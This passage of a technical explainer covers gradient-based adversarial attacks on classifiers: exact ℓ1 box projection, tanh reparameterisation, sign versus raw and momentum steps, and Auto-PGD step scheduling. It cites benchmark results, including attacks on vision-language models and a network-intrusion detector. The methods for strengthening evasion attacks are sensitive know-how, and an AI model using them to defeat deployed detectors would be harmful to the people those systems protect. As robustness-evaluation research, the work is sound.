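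The ordinary ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount, λ, from the size of every change and sets any negative result to zero. λ is the amount that makes the remaining sizes add up to the budget. In the table above, λ = 2 turned (3, 0.5) into (1, 0).

Now let x = (0.9, 0.5), y = (1.4, 0.6) and ε = 0.5. The changes are 0.5 and 0.1, which together exceed the budget by 0.1, so the ball projection uses λ = 0.05 and gives (1.35, 0.55). Clipping then gives (1, 0.55). The exact answer is (1, 0.6), because the first feature can only rise by 0.1, which makes the total change 0.2 and keeps it within the budget. The two-stage method therefore reduces the second feature's change unnecessarily.

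For the exact projection, let γᵢ be the room that feature i has in the direction of its change, which is 1 − xᵢ if it rises and xᵢ if it falls. The size of its change after projection is

max(0, min(|yᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)).

If λ = 0 satisfies the budget, the calculation is finished. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the sizes of the changes add up to ε. It acts as a penalty on each unit of change. Minimising ½(|yᵢ − xᵢ| − s)² + λs over the size s gives s = |yᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, which is then clipped to the range [0, γᵢ].

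The two-stage method also subtracts λ and clips, but it sets λ without accounting for how much clipping will remove. If the budget in the example were 0.15, the exact method would use λ = 0.05 and give (1, 0.55). The two-stage method would use λ = 0.35, which reduces the second change to zero and gives (1, 0.5).

Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage result is never further from x, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact one. It is strictly closer whenever the ball projection falls outside the valid range and the exact projection uses the whole budget. The attack then lands inside the ball and has trouble reaching the surface, where the points with the highest loss are likely to be. In a simulation, steps that changed fewer than 50 features landed far inside the ball under the two-stage method, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. SLIDE is in this range, since it changes about 31 features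 per step.

A program can find the exact λ quickly. As λ rises, the total change falls linearly, with the slope changing only when some feature leaves its limit or reaches zero. With d features there are at most 2d such values of λ, so the program sorts them and works through the list until the total meets the budget. This takes O(d log d) time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Sorting-based methods for the ordinary ℓ1 projection take O(d log d) time too. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) also gives the form of the solution, but Croce and Hein added the algorithm and the analysis of its running time.

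### Why the best ℓ1 step changes more features

The box also changes the best direction for the step. Without it, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget and a linear loss should use the whole budget on the feature with the largest derivative. In an image, that feature soon reaches 0 or 1, so the attacker has to use the rest on the feature with the next largest derivative, and so on until the budget runs out.

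With a budget of 12 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the best step must change at least 12 features to use the whole budget, and usually more, because most pixels have less than their full range left. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a pixel can move by one half on average before reaching its limit, and the expected number of changed features is about 24.67. Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly, so this number is a rough guide rather than a setting to copy.

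Croce and Hein built these findings into an attack called ℓ1-APGD. It starts by changing a fifth of all features at each step, then adjusts that number based on the best perturbation found so far. The stronger version runs 30% of its iterations in a ball with three times the budget, 30% in one with twice the budget and the remaining 40% in the ball with the actual budget, projecting onto the new ball at each change. The best points probably lie on the surface of the final ball but inside the larger ones, where they are easier to approach.

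To isolate the effect of the projection, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, another earlier PGD attack and the two versions of their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, on two CIFAR-10 models, once with each kind of projection. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for ℓ1-APGD. Croce and Hein plot these results without giving exact figures, so the next table compares complete attacks instead. It shows robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, after 100 iterations with a budget of 12.

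| Training of the model | Clean accuracy | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 |
| Against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 82.1 | 53.2 | 49.7 |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 88.7 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

ℓ1-APGD was stronger than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 models they tested, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. The exception was a model known to obscure its gradients, where an attack that used no gradients beat both. The projection accounts for only part of these gains, since ℓ1-APGD also adapts its steps and starts in larger balls. The extra calculations cost little: one run on 1,000 images took 27 seconds, against 25 for SLIDE.

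The choice of attack mattered even more in adversarial training. A model trained against ten-step SLIDE kept resisting SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero. Training against ten-step ℓ1-APGD avoided this. Croce and Hein have no firm explanation, but they suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of features, so the model learns to resist only perturbations of that kind.

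### A shared budget with a limit on each feature

The exact formula also works when each feature has its own interval. The room γᵢ is then the distance from xᵢ to the limit in the direction of the change. To handle the fraudster's money budget from the previous section, where a unit of change in feature i costs cᵢ, the projection subtracts λcᵢ instead of λ, so expensive changes shrink the most.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much ℓ1 attacks rely on large changes to a few features by keeping the ℓ1 budget and capping the change to each feature. They also compared projecting onto this region at every step with ignoring the cap until the attack finished and then clipping. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded about 92% of the time with projection at every step and 46.7% of the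 time with clipping at the end. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, the rates were about 92% and 3.8%.

Late clipping is so harmful here because it wastes part of the budget. When the attack projects at every step, it can use other features to take up the budget that the cap keeps it from using on the first few. Late clipping probably harms FMN most because FMN's perturbations are only just large enough to work, so almost any reduction makes them fail.

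With projection at every step, the attacks usually didn't need large changes. Shirian and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model. For each, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate. These caps were all 32/255 or lower, and they typically reduced the largest change to any feature by 80%. Some adversarially trained models behaved differently. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, every cap they tried eliminated more than 5% of ℓ1-APGD's successes. This may be because such training mainly protects against small changes, which leaves large ones as the best option.

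On an ImageNet model, adding a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate of ℓ1-APGD from 63.5% to 78.8%. The capped region lies inside the uncapped one, so it cannot contain more adversarial examples, and the uncapped search must have missed many that were within its limits.

If the shared limit is on the number of changed features, the attack should again clip before selecting which changes to keep. Suppose only one feature may change, and a step takes one pixel from 0.95 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.8. The first change is larger, but clipping to 1 reduces it to 0.05, so keeping the second gives a point closer to the step's result.

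### Replacing the limits with a change of variable

An attack can also avoid projection by describing each feature with a new variable that has no limits. Carlini and Wagner did this because clipping can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as those with momentum. For a general box, their method sets

x′ᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ) · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every value of wᵢ gives an allowed value of x′ᵢ. The attack takes ordinary gradient steps in w and never needs to clip.

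Carlini and Wagner used the limits 0 and 1 and controlled the size of the perturbation with a penalty. Addad and colleagues also put the budget into the limits, so each feature can have its own budget. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup and Adaptive Step Size* (2024) also uses tanh to replace both clips. Addad and colleagues' attack starts at w = 0, the middle of each interval, which may not be the original value. In the credit example, the original income is 40 and its interval is [0, 90], so the attack would start at 45.

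The drawback appears near the limits. If p is the feature's position in its interval, from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper, the chain rule gives

dx′ᵢ/dwᵢ = 2(uᵢ − lᵢ) · p(1 − p).

The derivative of x′ with respect to w is largest in the middle of the feature's range and falls to zero at both limits. At 99% of the way from one limit to the other, it is about 1/25 of its value in the middle. A plain gradient step there moves the feature only about 1/640 as far as it would from the middle, because the small derivative reduces both the step in w and the change in x′ that this step produces. If the gradient changes sign, a clipped feature can leave its limit on the next step, but a feature near its limit under tanh may stay there for a long time.

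The width of the interval has a similar double effect. For the same derivative of the loss, a feature whose interval is ten times as wide moves a hundred times as far from the middle. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner mostly used, partly offsets both problems by taking relatively larger steps in variables whose recent gradients have been small.

A feature that starts exactly at a limit, such as a black pixel, would need an infinite value of w. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by making the scale slightly wider than the valid range. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports a more general numerical instability when tanh is used to limit changes to a network's internal features instead of the input pixels.

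Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping pixels valid on MNIST: a tanh change of variable, projection after each step, and clipping inside the loss function. Each attack sought the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. With the best of their seven loss functions, all three succeeded every time. For randomly chosen labels, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. Clipping inside the loss can leave a feature stuck beyond its limit, where its gradient is zero. With one of the weaker loss functions, projection succeeded 74% of the time and tanh 44%.

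## Choosing the direction of the step

Before each projection, the attack turns the gradient into a step. Most attacks with a separate limit on each feature use sign steps, which ignore the sizes of the derivatives. Sign steps are the best choice when the loss is linear, but researchers disagree about how much they weaken the attack when the loss is curved.

### The best step for a linear loss

Close to the current point x′, the loss is roughly linear. If a step changes feature i by dᵢ, then

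L(x′ + d) ≈ L(x′) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ,

where gᵢ is the derivative for feature i. Suppose that no feature may move by more than α in one step. Each product gᵢdᵢ involves only one feature, so the attack can maximise the products separately. The best dᵢ is α if gᵢ is positive and −α if gᵢ is negative. This is the sign step, and it raises the linear approximation by α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If gᵢ is zero, every change between −α and α is equally good, as *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) notes. Attack code normally leaves such a feature where it is.

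The sizes of the derivatives don't matter here because moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. A feature should move by the full α whether its derivative is 5 or 0.01.

Other limits on the step lead to other directions. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) set out the three standard cases in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*. The table applies them to the gradient (0.5, 0.1).

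| Limit on the step | Best step | Rise in a linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change at most 1 | (1, 1) | 0.60 |
| Straight-line length at most 1 | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.51 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |

The second row is the raw gradient direction, and the third is the simplest sparse ℓ1 step. The raw gradient is the steepest direction per unit of straight-line distance, but a box limits the change in each feature separately rather than the straight-line distance.

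### Why perturbations end at their limits

The same argument applies to the whole box. If the loss is linear, it is highest at a corner, where each feature is at one end of its interval. A box with n features of non-zero width has 2ⁿ corners, but we can find the one with the highest loss from the signs of the derivatives, without a search. In the credit-scoring example, the highest score was at (90, 2, 0.4, 30), with every changeable feature at a limit. Repeated sign steps reach this corner and stay there.

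A single full-budget sign step can find the worst point in the box exactly even when the loss isn't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this holds for logistic regression, where the loss is a curved function of a linear score but always rises as the score moves the wrong way. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after this step, with ε = 0.25.

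A convex loss, one that curves upwards, also reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Along any line segment, such a loss is highest at one of the two ends, so the attack can move each feature in turn to one of its limits without lowering the loss. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network built from these units is linear within patches of the input space that meet at folds, and the cross-entropy loss is convex within each patch. Unless the loss is flat, it can therefore peak inside the box only at a fold.

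Boundary share, the fraction of features that sit at one of their limits, measures how close a perturbation is to a corner. It is a poor measure of an attack's strength because one sign step with α = ε moves every feature with a non-zero derivative to a limit, whether or not the model then makes a mistake.

### When the maximum is not at a corner

At the highest point of a smooth loss, a feature can lie strictly between its limits only if its derivative there is zero. Otherwise a small move one way or the other would raise the loss. For example, let

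L = x₂ − (x₁ − 0.3)²,

with both features between −1 and 1. The maximum is at (0.3, 1), where the second feature is at its limit and the first is not.

Sign steps cannot settle on such a point unless they happen to land on it. Starting from x₁ = 0 with steps of 0.2, the first feature alternates between 0.2 and 0.4. Raw steps shrink as the derivative shrinks. With α = 0.25, they halve the remaining distance each time, moving the feature to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hill whose summit is inside the box. Sign steps oscillate some way from the summit, while rescaled raw steps come close to it.

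Curvature also limits how far a single gradient remains useful. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that one-step attacks on Inception v3 became less successful once the budget was large, which they attribute to the linear approximation. Attacks that recomputed the gradient after every small step soon succeeded on every image.

### What the sign step discards

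The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a series of papers that criticise the sign step for ignoring the sizes of the derivatives. With two features, a sign step has only eight possible directions, as *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out. Cheng and colleagues measure the angle θ between the gradient and the sign step:

cos θ = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) / (√n · ‖g‖₂).

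For the gradient (0.5, 0.1), the angle is 33.7°. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 37° for a large number of features.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a raw step of the same straight-line length would raise the loss more than the sign step. With this gradient, the sign step (1, 1) raises a linear loss by 0.60, while a raw step of equal length, (1.39, 0.28), raises it by 0.72. But if the box lets the first feature change by only 1, clipping reduces the raw step to (1, 0.28), which raises the loss by 0.53, less than the sign step does. The clipped raw step is still closer in direction to the gradient, so a smaller angle does not guarantee a larger gain inside a box. Raw steps have the advantage while there is plenty of room, but lose it as features reach their limits.

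Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of rescaling raw steps. One gives the raw step the same straight-line length as the sign step, and the other balances the step's length against the amount of clipping. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ten steps and a budget of 16 on the 255-point scale. Sign steps already fooled the model under attack almost every time, which left little room to improve. Rescaling helped in transfer, where adversarial examples made for one model are used against another. Examples made for Inception v3 with sign steps fooled the related Inception v4 29.4% of the time. The two rescaled steps raised this to 41.9% and 48.7%.

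Some of the gain in transfer may come from larger perturbations, not just better directions. Each sign step moved a feature by a tenth of its limit, so the feature reached that limit only if all ten steps went the same way. Raw steps could take features with large derivatives to their limits much sooner.

### Raw steps with an unclipped running total

In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked why raw steps usually do worse than sign steps on the model under attack, and proposed a version of the raw step that does better than sign steps. Their main test attacks an adversarially trained ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They tuned the step size separately for each method. The table gives the results in percent.

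| | Sign steps | Raw steps | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after 1 step | 65.51 | 58.74 | 55.65 |
| Robust accuracy after 3 steps | 46.74 | 46.70 | 45.14 |
| Robust accuracy after 7 steps | 43.19 | 44.54 | 42.88 |
| Boundary share after 1 step | 31.7 | 24.2 | 34.5 |
| Boundary share after 7 steps | 86.9 | 59.1 | 70.6 |

Raw steps did better than sign steps at first but worse from the fourth step on. Many pixels with small derivatives had hardly moved from their original values, because every feature shares the same step size. A step size large enough to move those pixels would push others from one limit to the other whenever their derivatives changed sign.

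Yang and colleagues keep the raw gradient but change what the attack remembers. Each feature has a hidden variable hᵢ, which starts at zero and can grow beyond the feature's limit. Each step then works as follows:

1. Clip a copy of h to the box. This copy is the perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient g at x + δ, which is always an allowed input.
3. Add αg to h itself, without clipping the result.

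After the last step, the attack clips h once more and returns the result. This differs from the late clipping in the previous section, where the attack computed gradients at points outside the feasible region.

Suppose a feature's limit is 1 and its hidden variable has reached 4, so its perturbation is 1. If the gradient then reverses and each step subtracts 0.5 from the hidden variable, the perturbation stays at 1 for six steps and falls to 0.5 on the seventh. With ordinary clipping, it would fall to 0.5 on the first step.

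The hidden variable is α times the sum of all the gradients so far, so a feature turns back only when the later gradients outweigh the earlier ones. Optimisation researchers call this lazy projection. It makes no difference to a feature whose gradient always pushes the same way, since both methods hold it at the same limit. The running total prevents a pointless move when the gradient reverses briefly, but it also delays the response to a lasting reversal, possibly beyond the end of a seven-step attack.

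The first row of the table shows that the methods also differed in step size. Raw steps and the hidden-variable method both started from the original image, so their first updates would be identical if α were the same. The three-point gap after one step must therefore come from a larger α. The running total may make larger steps usable because it stops features from jumping between their limits.

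### Do larger moves gain more?

Yang and colleagues explain the success of sign steps by their size. In their account, a larger change to the perturbation brings a larger gain in loss, and sign steps keep more pixels moving towards their limits. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a squared-error loss. In simplified form, it states that

Lₜ₊₁ − Lₜ ≤ C · Δ · (√Lₜ₊₁ + √Lₜ),

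where Lₜ is the loss after step t, Δ is the size of the change and C depends on the network's weights. This is an upper bound on the gain. A large step in the wrong direction could lower the loss without breaking it. The theorem therefore allows larger moves to gain more, but it doesn't show that they do.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements count against the idea. From the fourth step on, raw steps changed the average pixel more than sign steps did, but produced a weaker attack. Over all seven steps, the average pixel moved a total of about 0.037 under the hidden-variable method, 0.046 under raw steps and 0.052 under sign steps, on a scale of 0 to 1, yet the hidden-variable method lowered accuracy most. They attribute its success to the higher loss it had reached in earlier steps. That loss also appears in the bound, but an upper bound cannot establish that it caused the success either.

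The improvement over sign steps is only 0.31 points, or 31 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The sign attack began at random points and the other two at the original images, but this hardly affected the results. With random starts for all three, robust accuracy was 43.20% for sign steps, 44.65% for raw steps and 42.91% for the hidden-variable method.

Yang and colleagues made the same comparison in 19 settings, covering various models and budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The hidden-variable method beat sign steps in 17 settings, by 1.15 points in one and by less than one point in the rest, and tied in the other two. Ordinary raw steps beat sign steps in four settings, three on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, by at most 0.44 points. Elsewhere they could do much worse, trailing sign steps by 4.9 points on one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 16/255.

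More steps reduce the difference further. Yang and colleagues also tested APGD, a 100-step version of PGD that adapts its step size. Replacing its first two steps with hidden-variable steps lowered final robust accuracy by 0 to 0.33 points on 11 models. An evaluator with time for a long attack therefore gains little from the method.

The effect on adversarial training looks much larger. A ResNet trained against five hidden-variable steps kept 44.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 29.3% for one trained against five sign steps. However, the hidden-variable network's accuracy on clean images was eight points lower. With ten training steps, the accuracies under attack were 47.2% and 38.2%, respectively. The sign-trained networks may be unusually weak, because Mądry and colleagues' network, trained against seven sign steps, kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack at the same budget.

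### Momentum

Momentum is an older way to make an attack remember past gradients. It keeps the sign step but applies it to a running total. Dong and colleagues use the update

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁,

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(m),

where μ, the decay factor, sets how much of the old total survives. They divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because gradients vary greatly in size between steps. If μ = 0, the attack uses ordinary sign steps. If μ = 1, m is the sum of all the rescaled gradients so far, much like the hidden variable.

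Suppose a feature's rescaled derivatives over three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. An ordinary sign attack moves the feature up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the total after the third step is 0.4, so the feature moves up a third time.

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using ten steps and a limit of 16 on the 255-point scale. With full access to Inception v3, the attack fooled that model every time, with or without momentum. Momentum mainly improved transfer to other models. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it. A single sign step of size 16 achieved 28.2%, so taking ten steps without momentum made the examples transfer less well. In tests with μ between 0 and 2, transfer peaked near μ = 1.

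Dong and colleagues think that ordinary repeated steps climb narrow peaks specific to one model, and that momentum helps the attack leave them. They found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also offer the simpler explanation that steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm. Each step was a tenth of the budget, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so every reversal left a feature further from its limit.

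Neither explanation implies that momentum finds more failures in a model that the evaluator has full access to. The single-model tests could not have shown this advantage, because ordinary sign steps already succeeded almost every time.

### Replacing the sign with accumulated gradients

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the observation that, for any non-zero derivative,

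sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²).

A sign step is a raw step in which each feature's derivative is divided by its current absolute value. One proposal is to divide instead by a number that also depends on derivatives from earlier steps. In the simplest version, this number is the square root of the average of all the feature's squared derivatives so far, as in AdaGrad, a method for training networks.

If a feature's derivatives are 4, 4 and then −1, a sign step moves it back by the full α. The new rule divides the latest derivative by the square root of the average square, (16 + 16 + 1)/3 = 11, so it moves the feature back by only about 0.3α. A weak reversal therefore produces a small correction, and features can take steps of different lengths. The "adaptive matrix" of the title is a diagonal matrix of these divisors, one per feature.

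Their main method, AdaMI, combines this with momentum. It keeps a momentum total mᵢ for each feature and a running average of its square,

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ²,

and moves the feature by αₜmᵢ/√vᵢ before clipping, where αₜ is the step size at step t. With β = 0 this is Dong and colleagues' attack again. Larger values of β give more weight to the past.

The theoretical case for the change is that sign steps can fail to converge. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example that becomes, in the form of an attack,

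L = −|x₁ − x₂| − 0.5|x₁ + x₂|.

The loss is highest at (0, 0). At (1.5, 0.5) the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so a sign step lowers the first feature and raises the second by the same amount, which leaves their sum at 2. The two derivatives have opposite signs wherever the sum is positive and the gradient exists, so sign steps cannot reach the maximum, whatever their sizes. A raw gradient step makes progress because it reduces the sum by α.

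This example depends on the sharp ridges in the loss. Karimireddy and colleagues also give examples with smooth losses, but those need noisy gradients, and an attack on a fixed network normally computes the gradient exactly. They acknowledge that sign steps converge when the loss is smooth and the noise is small enough. For smooth losses without limits on the features, Balles and colleagues give a guarantee of the same form for raw steps and for sign steps scaled by the gradient's ℓ1 norm. ReLU networks do have folds, so the example is relevant to attacks, but it does not show how often real attacks get stuck this way.

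Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere in the box, and if the steps and momentum shrink over time. The proof applies to the average of all the points visited, whereas their attack returns the last one. They justify assuming concavity by noting that a successful attack raises the loss and that the box is small. But an attack can also raise a linear or convex loss, and Mądry and colleagues' runs ended at many separate peaks, which a concave loss does not have.

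The transfer results are modest. Tao and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 8/255 and ten steps. Momentum with sign steps and AdaMI both always succeeded on that model. AdaMI raised the transfer rate from 36.8% to 38.4% against Inception v3, and from 26.0% to 28.0% against Swin-T, a different type of network. It also raised FID, a statistical measure of how much the altered images differ from the originals as a set, from 30.3 to 34.6. Tao and colleagues concede that the improvement is marginal in some cases.

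Their attacks on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, are more relevant to an evaluator with full access. The models answered questions about text in pictures, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers. In half of the tests, the prompt also included the text that a separate program had read from the picture.

| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | Momentum with sign steps | AdaMI |
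|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |

AdaMI lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points more than PGD, while momentum alone changed it by at most 1.2 points. AdaMI's gains over sign steps are the largest in any of the full-access comparisons, but they may come partly from larger steps rather than better directions. Tao and colleagues set the basic step size to a tenth of the budget for every attack and tuned β for AdaMI. Because vᵢ starts at zero, AdaMI's first step moves each feature by α₁/√(1 − β), or about three times α₁ if β is 0.9. A fair test would also tune the step size of the sign attacks, as Yang and colleagues did.

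Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used in their attacks, also behaves like a sign step with a separate scaling factor for each variable. When Balles and colleagues shuffled these factors at random among the variables, or replaced them with their average, Adam trained image classifiers about as well as before. If attacks behave the same way, the overall length of the step may matter more than how the method divides it among the features.

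## Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the starting point

The evaluator has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. Steps that are too small never reach the limits, and steps that are too large jump back and forth over the highest point. Either mistake can make a model look more robust than it is.

### How many steps it takes to reach a limit

With sign steps, feature i moves by αᵢ each time. If its interval extends εᵢ on either side of the original value, the feature needs

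- εᵢ/αᵢ steps to go from the centre to a limit, and
- 2εᵢ/αᵢ steps to cross from one limit to the other,

rounded up to a whole number. With a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, it takes 30 steps to reach a limit and 60 to cross the interval. If one side of the interval is longer than the other, the count for each side is its length divided by αᵢ.

These counts assume that every step goes in the same direction. A step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, because the next one only undoes it. Ten steps of ε/10 from the centre reach a limit only if none goes the wrong way, but ten steps of 2ε/10 can still reach a limit after two wrong steps. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses 2ε divided by the number of steps, which is the smallest step size that lets a feature cross its whole interval.

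Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effect of steps that fall short. They ran ten-step PGD on a neural network that detects attacks in network traffic from standardised features. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30.

| Step size | Furthest possible move in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6 |
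| 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4 |

A single step of the full budget lowered average accuracy to 71.3%, so the three smallest step sizes made PGD weaker than the one-step attack. None of the three can reach the limits at the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute this to clipping at small budgets, but clipping leaves a feature at its limit, where the single step would also have put it. They also give the total of ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30, when it is 0.10. They describe the problem as specific to standardised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels.

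### What the loss curve shows

Plotting the loss after each step reveals many bad settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the loss is still climbing when the attack ends. If the steps are too large, the loss rises quickly and then jumps up and down, or levels off below the value that smaller steps would reach.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turn the first of these signs into an automatic check. After every step, they record the best loss found so far. If the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement, they count the attack as unfinished and recommend larger steps or more steps.

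A flat curve is harder to interpret, because sign steps can oscillate around a maximum inside the interval, as in the previous section. Suppose there is one feature, its change δ can range from −1 to 1, and the loss is

L(δ) = −(δ − 0.3)².

The maximum is 0, at δ = 0.3. Sign steps of 0.25 from the original value give the following run.

| Step | δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.0025 |
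| 2 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.04 |

The attack alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 for as long as it runs. The best loss stops improving after the first step, so a long run would pass the check for unfinished attacks without reaching the maximum. Restarting from 0.25 with steps of 0.0625 moves the feature to 0.3125, where the loss is about −0.00016. The attack then alternates between 0.3125 and 0.25, and getting closer requires an even smaller step.

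With a fixed sign step, the closest value the feature takes may still be half a step from such a maximum. An attack therefore benefits from large steps at first, to cover the interval, and smaller steps later.

The cosine similarity between successive gradients, which Durgule recorded alongside the loss, can also show oscillation. Values near 1 mean the direction is steady, and negative values mean it keeps reversing. The similarity curves looked alike for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracy, so they are more useful for diagnosing an attack than for comparing models.

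### When the attack repeats itself

A feature that starts in the centre and moves by a quarter of its budget at each step can take only nine values. With many features, the number of combinations is vast but finite, so a long enough run must return to one it has already visited. If the attack has no momentum and the network has no randomness, it will then repeat the same sequence forever.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues use this to save computation in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Their attack stores a short code for each perturbation and stops when a code recurs. They tested it on 12 robust image classifiers, with steps of ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was the same as under the full attack. On eight of the models, the attack needed about 90% to 96% fewer steps. On two others, it saved less than 2% of the steps, because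 most runs that failed to fool the model did not repeat a perturbation within 1,000 steps.

Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the box. A point is on the boundary if even one feature is at a limit, which is almost always true when there are thousands of features. The other features can still alternate inside their own intervals, as in the example above, so the oscillating features were not necessarily at their limits.

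### How Auto-PGD adjusts the step

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with very large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that the evaluator has to choose only the number of steps. For a box with equal budgets, it works as follows:

1. Set the step size α to 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole interval in one step.
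2. Take a sign step and clip the result to get a proposed point z.
3. Combine the proposed move with the previous one, and clip again:
   xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, decide whether to halve α. After halving it, continue from the best point on record.

The third step gives the new move a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25. This momentum acts on the moves, whereas Dong and colleagues' version acts on the gradients.

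The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The gap to the next checkpoint is 19%, and each later gap is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

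The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and returns to its starting value on the fourth, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, but the attack makes no progress.

In the one-feature example, the first four steps of Auto-PGD lead to 1, −0.25, 0.375 and −0.5. The third point is close to the maximum, and the fourth overshoots it. The overshoot does little harm because the attack has saved 0.375 and can return to it, or to a better point found since, when it halves the step.

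### Auto-PGD compared with fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. These versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. The comparison is demanding because the best version was chosen separately for each model.

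Average robust accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD (54.00%) than under momentum PGD with steps of ε/4 (54.84%), the fixed-step version that most often did best. Changing the loss function made more difference. Average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53% with a loss based on the gap between the model's scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, rescaled so that the overall size of the scores does not affect it.

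The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of them, with cross-entropy loss and no momentum in the fixed-step attacks.

| Training method and data | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
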